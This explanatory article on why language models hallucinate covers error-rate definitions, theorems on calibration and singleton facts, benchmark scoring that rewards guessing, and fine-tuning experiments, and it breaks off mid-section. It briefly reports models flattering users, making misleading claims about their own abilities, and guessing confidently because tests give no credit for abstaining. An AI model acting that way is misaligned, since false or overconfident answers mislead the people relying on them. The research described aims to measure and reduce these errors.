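# Reducing hallucinations in language models with and without web access, and how automated graders check facts

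## What counts as a hallucination, with and without web access

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Their answers are fluent and often right, but occasionally contain false statements that read like the true ones around them. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

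*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of hallucination without web search. The researchers asked three popular models for the title of first author Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title and the year 2002, DeepSeek gave a different title from Harvard in 2005, and Llama gave a third from MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong.

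Developers try to reduce these errors both when the model can look things up on the web and when it must answer from memory. They mostly measure progress with a grader, a second language model that judges whether the first one's claims are correct.

### How a model learns to answer

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

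Those probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and after each prediction the training program adjusts the model to make the actual next token more probable. This teaches the model grammar and many facts, because a model that has stored the capital of France is better at continuing a sentence about it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that none of this text is labeled true or false.

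After pretraining, a language model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then shape how it answers through post-training. They may train it to imitate good answers, or to produce the kind of answer people prefer when comparing two.

They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score, called the reward, can stand for almost anything. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on its tests of the model, the company scored answers for flattery and used the score as a reward. It also gave the model impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish them.

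### Browsing on and browsing off

A model with browsing on can search the web and read pages while it answers, while a model with browsing off has only what it learned in training and any text the user supplied. Even with browsing on, a model such as ChatGPT can answer without searching. It may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, according to OpenAI's help pages. An error rate measured with browsing on may therefore mix answers the model looked up with answers drawn from its training.

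Both settings matter because people use models in both. ChatGPT has browsing on by default. Many other products use a model through its API (application programming interface), which lets a program send text to the model and get a reply. The programmer must list web search among the tools in the request, as OpenAI's developer documentation explains, and even then the model chooses whether to use it. Many API queries do not use browsing, which OpenAI gave as its reason for training GPT-5 both to browse effectively and to make fewer false statements when it relies on its own knowledge.

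Hallucination scores measured with web access are not directly comparable to scores measured without it. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI compared ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks online and can always browse, with a browsing version of an older model, o3. OpenAI noted that o3's scores were better there than in o3's own system card because the earlier tests had run without browsing.

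### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

A model's claim can be false, or the source that the model cites or the user gave it may not support the claim. Either failure can happen without the other, with browsing on or off. One example question, adapted from *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), is "Where did the most recent Summer Olympics take place?" The right answer is Paris, in 2024.

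Without web access, a model whose training text ends in September 2023 will say that the most recent Summer Olympics were in Tokyo, which was true then but is false now. A worse model will say Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games. A claim can only be unsupported relative to a source, and without web access the source is usually something the user pasted in. Bang and colleagues imagine a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars. If the user asks where the document says they were held and the model answers Paris, the answer is true about the world but wrong about the document. Similarly, someone who asks what a contract provides wants the terms of that contract, even if they are unusual.

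Now suppose the model can browse. It opens a page from 2022, answers Tokyo and links to the page. The page supports the claim, but the claim is false. If the model instead answers Paris but links to a page that covers only the plans for Los Angeles in 2028, the claim is true but the page doesn't support it. If the model misread that same page and answered Los Angeles, the claim would be both false and unsupported.

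Wrong and conflicting web pages are common. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. While checking the questions, they found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. People also misread sources. When an extra worker answered 1,000 of the questions as a quality check, six answers contradicted the source the worker had cited.

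Researchers disagree about which of these errors count as hallucinations. Bang and colleagues use the term only for text that conflicts with the model's training data (extrinsic) or with the text supplied to it (intrinsic). They treat false claims about the world as a separate problem of "factuality". By their definition, the Cape Town answer is a hallucination, but the Tokyo answer is not, because it matches what the model learned. They separate the two problems because the fixes differ. Teaching a model to decline when it is unsure stops it from inventing things, but an out-of-date model needs new information.

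That is a sensible way to look for causes, but it is harder to use for measurement. Outsiders rarely know what a model's training data contained (Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in), and a person who receives the Tokyo answer is misinformed either way. OpenAI measures whether claims are true, using graders that check them on the web. It also uses the word in a quite different sense in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September 2026 announcement of that model, where a "capability-hallucination" test counts the model's misleading claims about its own abilities.

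### Three rates under one name

A model can answer a short factual question correctly, answer it incorrectly, or abstain by declining or admitting that it does not know. Under the grading rules of Wei and colleagues, a wrong answer still counts as wrong when the model hedges. For example, an answer is wrong if the model names the correct goalscorer but adds that it thinks, without being sure, that another player scored too. Advice to browse the internet counts as not attempting the question.

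Suppose a model faces 100 questions, gets 55 right and 40 wrong, and declines 5. (These are the proportions that OpenAI published for GPT-5's main reasoning model on SimpleQA without web access.) Accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, is 55%. The 40 wrong answers can then yield three different error rates, depending on what one divides by:

- Of all 100 questions, 40% got a wrong answer. OpenAI publishes this figure as the hallucination rate.
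- Of the 95 questions that the model attempted, 42% got a wrong answer. Bang and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for this share.
- Of the 45 questions that the model did not answer correctly, 89% got a wrong answer and the rest an abstention. This is the hallucination rate in the work of Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Partly correct answers, where there are any, also go into the number that they divide by. The company kept the formula in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version it launched in October 2026.

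The rates can also rank models differently, which is a bigger problem than the gap between 40% and 89%. The table adds two invented models to the example, one cautious and one knowledgeable.

| | Example model | Cautious model | Knowledgeable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / declined | 55 / 40 / 5 | 20 / 20 / 60 | 90 / 9 / 1 |
| Accuracy | 55% | 20% | 90% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 40% | 20% | 9% |
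| Wrong, of attempted questions | 42% | 50% | 9% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 89% | 25% | 90% |

The cautious model gives half as many wrong answers as the example model, but the answers it gives are more likely to be wrong. The knowledgeable model makes the fewest errors but has the worst result in the bottom row, because it almost never declines the few questions it can't answer correctly. The share of all questions shows how often a question will produce a false answer, while the share of attempted questions is the one to use when deciding whether to believe an answer already given. The bottom row shows what the model does when it lacks the right answer, so it is a poor guide to how many errors a user will see.

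Some evaluators combine right answers, wrong answers and abstentions into one score. Wei and colleagues suggest giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and minus *p* for a wrong one, then averaging. Jackson and colleagues set *p* at 1 and multiply the average by 100, which gives the example model 15, the cautious model 0 and the knowledgeable model 81. With *p* at 9, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right. The averages, before multiplying by 100, are then −3.05, −1.6 and 0.09, so the cautious model scores higher than the example model. The choice of *p* is a judgement about how much worse a false answer is than none, and it will differ with how the model is used.

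A model that declines every question scores 0 whatever the penalty *p* is, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would have placed fourth among the 36 they tested. An error rate therefore needs an abstention rate beside it. Bang and colleagues report a "false refusal rate", the share of questions that a model declines although the answer is in Wikipedia and so, presumably, in its training data.

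Whether a model declines the right questions depends on its calibration, which is how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. If a perfectly calibrated model gives each answer in a batch 75% confidence, three quarters of them are correct. Wei and colleagues measured calibration by asking models to state their confidence as a percentage, and also by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared.

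Calibration differs from accuracy. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence is perfectly calibrated but not very useful. Good calibration does help a developer decide when a model should decline to answer. If a well-calibrated model declines whenever its confidence is below 90%, the developer can expect at most one in ten of the remaining answers to be wrong. The OpenAI models that Wei and colleagues tested in 2024 consistently overstated their confidence, so applying the same cut-off to their stated confidence would have left a higher share of wrong answers.

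### Long answers

Most real answers run to several sentences and mix true statements with false ones, so a single label of right, wrong or declined doesn't describe them well. Evaluators split each answer into claims, each a single factual statement that makes sense on its own, and have a grader check them. The claim-level error rate is the share of checked claims that the grader judges false. The response-level error rate is the share of answers that contain at least one such claim.

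Suppose a model writes ten answers of ten claims each, and five of the 100 claims are false. The claim-level rate is 5%. The response-level rate is 10% if all five false claims are in one answer, and 50% if they are in five different answers. The response-level rate also tends to rise with answer length. If each claim independently has probability *e* of being false, an answer of *n* claims has probability 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ of containing at least one error. At a claim-level rate of 5%, this probability is 40% for ten claims and 64% for twenty. The formula is only a rough guide because real errors probably cluster, since a model that has confused two people will get several facts wrong together.

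What counts as an error also varies, even within one company. For GPT-5, OpenAI counted both minor and major errors in the claim-level rate, but only answers with a major error in the response-level rate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published a year later, counts answers with any error in the response-level rate. It also uses test conversations that users had flagged for factual mistakes, and OpenAI warns that the resulting rates are much higher than those in ordinary use. The response-level rates for the two models therefore should not be compared directly.

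A model can improve both rates by writing less. An answer with two claims, both true, has an error rate of zero but tells the reader much less than an answer with 20 claims, 18 of them true. Bang and colleagues address this by combining precision and recall. Precision is the share of claims that the reference pages support, here 90% for the long answer and 100% for the short one. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by a fixed target, which they set at 32, giving 56% for the long answer and 6% for the short one. The harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either part is low, is 69% for the long answer and 12% for the short one.

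The target of 32 is a choice about how much a good answer should contain, and many questions need less. A simpler remedy is to report the number of correct claims next to the error rates. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from the GPT-5 system card, shows the claim-level error rate, the response-level error rate and the number of correct claims per response for each model, so readers can see whether a model with fewer errors also gave less information.

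## Mathematical arguments for why language models state falsehoods

Some, but not all, of the falsehoods in a model's answers come from falsehoods in its training text. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model trained only on true statements will still produce false ones if it predicts its training text well, and they gave a way to estimate how many.

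### Facts that appear only once

The proof concerns arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One example in the paper is that a woman named Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. Whether 572 is smaller than 120,523 is not arbitrary, because a model that has learned the rule for comparing numbers can apply it to numbers it has never seen. Birthdays are arbitrary and make a convenient example.

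Suppose a training text contains 100 million birthday statements, all of them true, and 20 million of these give a birthday that appears nowhere else in the text. A method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about someone the text didn't cover. The estimate is the share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, here 20%. The text could easily have missed the facts that it states only once, so their number indicates how many others it did miss.

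Pretraining pushes the model to match these proportions. If the model gave all its probability to birthdays in the training data, it would predict very badly for the fifth of statements that are about new people. It does better by reserving about 20% of its probability for people whose birthdays were not in the training data. It has no information about which of the 365 dates is right for each of them, so it spreads that probability evenly. This improves prediction, but when the same model generates birthday statements, a fifth of them are about these people, and 364 in 365 of those are false. Its error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

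The general result of Kalai and Vempala is that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true facts ÷ possible falsehoods) − 7/√*n*

where *n* is the number of training documents. To see what miscalibration means here, take all the statements to which the model gives about the same probability. If the model is calibrated, then on average each of those statements appears in real text with that probability. A model that only recites its training text never states a falsehood, but it gives no probability to the 20% of birthday statements that are new. Its miscalibration is therefore at least 20 percentage points, which brings the bound down to zero.

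The third term is tiny for facts like the tuna sandwich, because the false combinations of person, food, place and day vastly outnumber the true ones. For birthdays there are only 364 false dates for each true one, so the term is at least 300/364, or 82%. That is far more than 20%, and at 99% certainty this version of the bound guarantees nothing about birthdays, though a later theorem fixes this.

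This bound can't be made much stronger. Kalai and Vempala show why with a deliberately useless model that, in the birthday example, would recite known facts 80% of the time and otherwise pick an unseen statement at random. The model is almost perfectly calibrated, yet at most 20% of its output is false.

The proof assumes a simplified world in which each document contains at most one fact, nothing changes over time, the model writes without a prompt, and no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that models might do better than the bound on real text, where a document can contain many facts. Their theory also doesn't explain why models became notorious for inventing references. Books and articles appear repeatedly in indexes, CVs and other people's references, so few of them should be facts seen only once. Kalai and Vempala suspect that models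 lack the capacity to store every title they read. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) reports experiments on how facts seen once, miscalibration and errors relate, but the strength of the relationship varied a lot with the model and the data.

### From generating statements to judging them

In September 2025, Kalai and Vempala, with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, extended the argument to errors of any kind in an OpenAI preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which kept the main theorems and added an experiment.

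The main idea is that generating valid statements is at least as hard as recognizing them. A model that rarely produces errors must give errors very little probability, so one could use its probabilities to tell valid statements from invalid ones. If nothing could tell them apart, no well-calibrated model can avoid generating errors. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take all the plausible statements on some topic and divide them into valid statements, *V*, and errors, *E*.
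2. Build a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked at random.
3. Let the language model take the test. It counts as answering "valid" if it gives the statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of possible errors, and "invalid" otherwise.
4. Call the share of items it gets wrong the misclassification rate.

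The theorem then holds for any model and any error-free training text:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

In the birthday example, suppose that every person is equally likely to come up, and that the model has learned 80% of the birthdays and gives every date equal probability for everyone else. It correctly rejects every false statement in the test, but it also rejects the true statements about people whose birthdays it hasn't learned, because it gives each a probability just under the cutoff. These make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 10%. Doubling this gives 20%. The second term is the ratio of valid statements to errors, 1/364, or about 0.3%, and *δ* is zero. The bound is therefore 19.7%, slightly below the true error rate of 19.9%.

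The factor of 2 comes from how the test weights each kind of mistake. If the model gives a false statement a probability above 1/|*E*|, that mistake adds 1/(2|*E*|) to the test's error rate, because false statements make up half the test and are equally likely. The model generates that statement with at least twice that probability. The other kind of mistake is rejecting true statements, as in the birthday example. A calibrated model gives its low-probability statements the same total probability as they have in real text, here 20%. The true ones can account for only a small part of that, since each gets at most 1/|*E*|, so the rest must go to falsehoods.

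The last term, *δ*, measures miscalibration at a single point. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in real text. Pretraining should make it small. If the gap were not zero, scaling all the probabilities above the cutoff by one factor would improve the model's predictions, so training would not yet have reached its best point. The same bound applies to any method that fits a model to the distribution of text, not only to predicting one word at a time.

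For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues turn the theorem into a new version of the earlier bound, this time with questions and with training text that sometimes answers "I don't know". The key quantity is the singleton rate, the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once divided by the number of training examples, *N*. With at least 99% probability, the error rate for birthdays is at least

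singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, a calibrated model is guaranteed to err on at least 18.0% of questions. Some calibrated model errs on at most 20.1%, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve is close to the singleton rate. With one million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to 7.7%. These rates assume that questions come in the same mix as the training text. People who ask about obscure figures more often than the text mentions them would see more errors.

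Examples of "I don't know" in the training text don't stop a pretrained model from stating falsehoods. The model learns to give an answer as often as the writers of that text did, even when it lacks the knowledge they had. For example, the writer of an obituary knew the date, but the model learns to state one whether or not it knows it.

### Poor models and bad data

The link between generating and judging also covers errors on facts that follow a pattern. These errors can occur because a type of model cannot represent the pattern. Kalai and colleagues give the example of the trigram model, an older design that chose each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", the model uses only the words "out of" both times, so it cannot choose correctly between "her mind" and "his mind". Half its answers must be wrong, however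 much text it trains on.

Modern models have had similar trouble counting letters. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to write out its reasoning before it answers, spells the word letter by letter and gets it right. The OpenAI preprint cites this as evidence that the fault lay in the model, not in missing data.

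The preprint also gives causes of falsehoods that better data would not necessarily fix. Nobody can decrypt a well-encrypted message without the key, so a model that offers a decryption will nearly always be wrong. Unusual questions can also mislead a model that has mostly seen the usual version. The preprint's example is "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?"

A model that imitates text full of misconceptions will repeat them. This effect is obvious, so there is no separate theorem for it. The theorems assume error-free training text because that makes their conclusion stronger. Real text contains errors, so one would expect error rates above the bounds. Post-training does reduce some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

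### Why tests reward guessing

Post-training could also teach a model to admit that it doesn't know a birthday, but often it hasn't. When Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers blame this failure on the way developers score their models.

Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Guessing a birthday then earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. On any question, however unsure the model is, an answer with some chance of being right scores better on average than abstaining. A developer who picks the model with the highest accuracy will therefore tend to pick one that guesses. Of the ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception, WildBench,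 has a language model grade replies on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair one with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" may still score worse than a falsehood.

OpenAI illustrated the problem with two of its own models, which answered the SimpleQA questions without web access. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and declined 52%. On accuracy alone o4-mini is slightly better, though it gave nearly three times as many false answers. If a right answer earns one point, a penalty of more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer is enough to put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead.

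Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison with and without telling both models to make their best guess. Without that instruction, o4-mini's accuracy was 20.6% and the newer model's was 16.0%. With it, o4-mini's was 20.2% and the newer model's was 21.8%. The newer model's lower accuracy without the instruction therefore came from declining questions rather than from knowing less.

The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The question includes an instruction to answer only if confidence is above a threshold *t*, because a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's answer has probability *q* of being right, its average score is *q* − (1 − *q*) × *t*/(1 − *t*), which is above zero exactly when *q* is above *t*.

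At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the preprint misprints it as 2). If the model is 60% confident in an answer, giving it scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the model should abstain. At 80% confidence, the average is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so it should answer. The *Nature* version mostly uses an equivalent rule that is easier to explain, which gives 0.75 points for abstaining and none for a wrong answer.

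Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. The SAT, the American college admissions test, once had them, and Wei and colleagues suggested them for SimpleQA. The preprint's new proposal is to state the penalty in the test's instructions. A model that is told the penalty can adjust how often it abstains, so the same model can do well whatever the penalty's size. When the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a cautious or a bold model scores higher. The preprint also recommends adding these instructions to mainstream tests, since one more hallucination test would have little influence alongside dozens of accuracy scores.

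Kalai and colleagues tested whether this would change which model a developer prefers. They added a simple safeguard to four models. Each model answers every SimpleQA question twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table shows average scores before and after the safeguard.

| | Scoring not stated, no penalty | Scoring not stated, penalty of 1 | Stated, no penalty | Stated, penalty of 1 |
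|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard lowers every model's score on ordinary accuracy, in the first column, and raises it in the other three columns. The third column is a slightly different comparison, because when the instructions rule out abstaining, the safeguard picks the better of the two answers instead. Stating a penalty of 1 also helped the models without the safeguard, most of all Grok 4, which rose from 0.02 to 0.22. The models evidently respond to the stakes, but far too little, since at stated penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the safeguard and would have done better to decline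 every question.

The mathematics is simple and hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the problem is due to how tests are scored. The theorem describes the best strategy for a given test, and applying it to ChatGPT's behavior requires a further assumption about how companies choose models. OpenAI itself grants that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. It also released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite the model's slightly lower accuracy, so it can resist the pressure to maximize accuracy. A company can also add a penalty for errors to its training reward without waiting for public tests to change.

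### How far the theorems reach

The bounds on errors depend on calibration and apply to pretrained models. Most people use models that have also had post-training, which tends to reduce calibration. In OpenAI's multiple-choice tests, which Kalai and Vempala reproduce, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. However, multiple-choice answers are only a rough guide to calibration in generated text, which is much harder to measure.

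The theorems also use "calibration" to mean that the probability a model gives to a piece of text matches how often such text occurs, whereas the word usually means that a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that always answers "I don't know" about obscure birthdays is badly calibrated in the theorems' sense, because the writers of its training text usually gave the date. It can still estimate very accurately how likely its best guess is to be right. A model can therefore report its confidence accurately while departing from what pretraining taught it.

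Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation* that giving up calibration isn't enough to solve the problem. They look at how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training text, which they call innovation. Under the earlier assumptions, few unseen statements are true and the model can't tell which. So if 5% of a model's output consists of birthdays it never read, nearly all of that 5% will be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. They also prove that more training text alone doesn't help a model that still makes statements outside it. One version of the earlier bound had left open the possibility that enough text would solve the problem, because that bound grew weaker as the text got longer.

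That conclusion depends on the assumption that the model can't tell which unseen statements are true. The assumption is reasonable for birthdays and lunches, but it fails for arithmetic and for much of what people want from a model, such as a summary of a new document or an inference from known facts. A good model can often get these right even though the statements are new.

The theory is less suited to long answers, such as biographies. OpenAI's preprint counts a whole response as an error if it contains at least one falsehood, so the theorem bounds the proportion of responses that contain errors but not the proportion of claims that are false.

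The singleton bound concerns facts that a model could not have learned from its training text. A model that can search the web may find these facts, for instance in an obituary, so the singleton rate no longer indicates how often it will be wrong. The scoring argument still applies in full, because some birthdays are on no web page. When a search finds nothing, a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards a guess. The preprint adds that search may not help with mistakes such as miscounted letters.

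### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a much broader claim, that every possible language model hallucinates, whatever its design or training data. Their proof uses diagonalization, Georg Cantor's method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. If the correct answer to question *n* must differ from the answers of all models from 1 through *n*, every model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

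The proof is valid, but it defines "truth" as a function built to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that facts about birthdays or medicine are like that. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) reports that *Nature*'s news pages and Wikipedia have nonetheless cited such results as fundamental limits on language models. A later paper, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), repeats the argument and concludes that even the largest and best-trained model will hallucinate on some queries, but notes that the proof assumes a truth defined outside the list of models.

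Suzuki and colleagues accept the theorem but question its importance. A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never be wrong in practice. For instance, it might fail only on questions longer than a million words, which nobody will ever ask. They prove that, with enough good training data and a suitable method, the probability of a hallucination can be made arbitrarily close to zero. If a real model hallucinates often, the cause must then be its data or its training, not the limits of computation. This answers the diagonal proof, but it doesn't cover facts such as birthdays that appear once or never in the training data. Models lack enough good data for those facts, and Suzuki and colleagues say that such gaps are outside their scope.

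OpenAI's preprint gives a simpler argument that hallucination is avoidable. A program could answer questions from a database, use a calculator for arithmetic, and say "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate if a hallucination is a false statement presented as fact. Under Xu and colleagues' definitions, however, its "I don't know" answers would count as hallucinations, because each question has one correct output and any other output is a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala had already warned readers not to take their own theorem as proof that hallucination is inevitable.

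A serious objection to abstention is that a model that keeps declining to answer will annoy people. In the second SimpleQA comparison, telling the newer model to guess produced 5.8 more right answers and 55.9 more wrong ones per 100 questions. At that rate, guessing is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than about a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. That may be true in a pub quiz, but hardly when the question is about medication. However, SimpleQA is unusually hard, and on easier questions a cautious model would lose more right answers for each error it avoids.

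Thresholds are hard to apply in practice because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how confident they want the model to be. Even a model that abstains correctly when told the penalty has to judge the stakes for itself in ordinary use. It can also give a partial answer. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, and a model that knew only that would be more helpful if it said so than if it refused or made up a date, but no label on a three-label test fits such a reply well.

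## Experiments on how false statements arise in training

The theorems give a minimum error rate for a calibrated model, but they don't describe how a real network comes to state a particular falsehood. To find out, researchers have changed one part of training at a time or examined the internals of trained models. Most used small models, which take little enough compute to retrain many times.

### Learning invented biographies

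Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model from scratch on computer-generated biographies of 64,000 fictional people. Each person had a unique name and six attributes, such as a birth date, a university and an employer. The biographies contained sentences such as "James Frida Zhu holds a degree in Statistics." No attribute followed from any other, so the model could predict them reliably only by remembering the person. The model had 44 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whereas most other models in this section have between 1.5 and 9 billion.

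The model learned in three stages. It first picked up general statistics, such as how common each university was. Its score then stopped improving for a while, at about the best level possible with these statistics and no information about individuals. Finally, it began to connect names with attributes.

The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 invented people who never appeared in training. The best prediction about such a person follows the general statistics, and the model's predictions did so at first. They became worse soon after the model began learning facts about the people in its training data, because it started giving high probability to particular wrong answers. The model remained less confident about the invented people than about those it had learned, so its confidence still gave some indication of whether a person had appeared in training.

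The model would have stated falsehoods about people it hadn't been trained on at every stage of training, since a birth date drawn from general statistics is nearly always wrong. Its unjustified confidence, however, appeared along with its knowledge. The mathematical account doesn't predict this confidence, because its theorems concern calibrated models. Zucchet and colleagues saw much the same pattern when they gradually added people during training, which suggests that the confidence wasn't simply a result of the original design, which repeated the same 64,000 people and didn't correct bad predictions about anyone else.

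### Teaching a trained model new facts

Post-training usually includes fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a smaller set of example answers. Some of those answers contain facts the model never learned, and researchers had long suspected that training on such answers teaches the model to make things up.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, an old, mid-sized Google model. To find out what the model knew, they collected 170 answers to each question, using ten different prompts. They called a fact unknown if the model never answered correctly, which happened for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized question sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions.

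The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and until then those facts did little harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned all of them. Accuracy had by then fallen from its peak of 43.0% to 38.8% when half the facts were unknown, and from 37.5% to 25.8% when all of them were. With all facts unknown, accuracy on questions the model had reliably answered before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

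A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × known facts learned − 8.3 × unknown facts learned

Both quantities are shares of the whole training set, so learning unknown facts that make up half the set lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on kinds of questions not in the fine-tuning data. For instance, learning where places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a habit of answering without knowledge.

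Later work confirmed the effect but questioned that explanation. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, peaked at 93% accuracy on known facts outside the fine-tuning data, then fell by about 15 points as it learned unknown facts. Its accuracy stayed stable when they fine-tuned it only on known facts.

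The researchers considered three explanations: the model might acquire a habit of guessing, it might run out of room for facts, or the new facts might interfere with similar old ones. To test these, they taught the model up to a million made-up places, each assigned to a real country. Some places had names blended from those of real cities, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Of the three explanations, only interference should make names do more damage than codes. Learning a million places with blended names lowered the model's accuracy on facts it had known by 39 points, while learning places with codes lowered it by between 0 and 4 points, however many the model learned.

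The researchers also made hybrids by replacing one or two tokens of each name with pieces of code. With 10,000 new places, the loss was 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the hybrids, and 10.3 for pure names. The loss was larger for the kinds of name that the model represented more like real cities before fine-tuning. The model represents Bergadena much as it represents Milan, so an adjustment that makes it answer "Greece" for Bergadena also pushes its answer for Milan toward Greece.

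*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their small model on facts about new people, it lost much of what it had learned about the earlier ones within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Further training on people it had already partly learned about did not cause a comparable loss.

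Interference is therefore a convincing explanation of how a model loses facts it once had. The singleton bound doesn't cover this source of error, since the bound concerns facts the model never had. But the experiment with made-up places covered only one kind of fact, the country a place is in. And Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model got the question right before fine-tuning, so their results can't show whether fine-tuning also makes a model more likely to guess about things it never knew.

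### How a model learns to treat unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) examined that second possibility in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model that is now old, and changed only the training answers to unfamiliar questions. They measured unfamiliarity by how badly the model did on a question before fine-tuning.

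One experiment used MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions with answers A to D. In one version of the training data, all four letters were equally common as the right answer. In another, the right answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. Models fine-tuned on either version did well on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, each model moved toward the best blind guess it had learned in training. The first model's probabilities approached an even spread over the four letters, while the second's approached half on B and half on C, even when the right answer was A or D.

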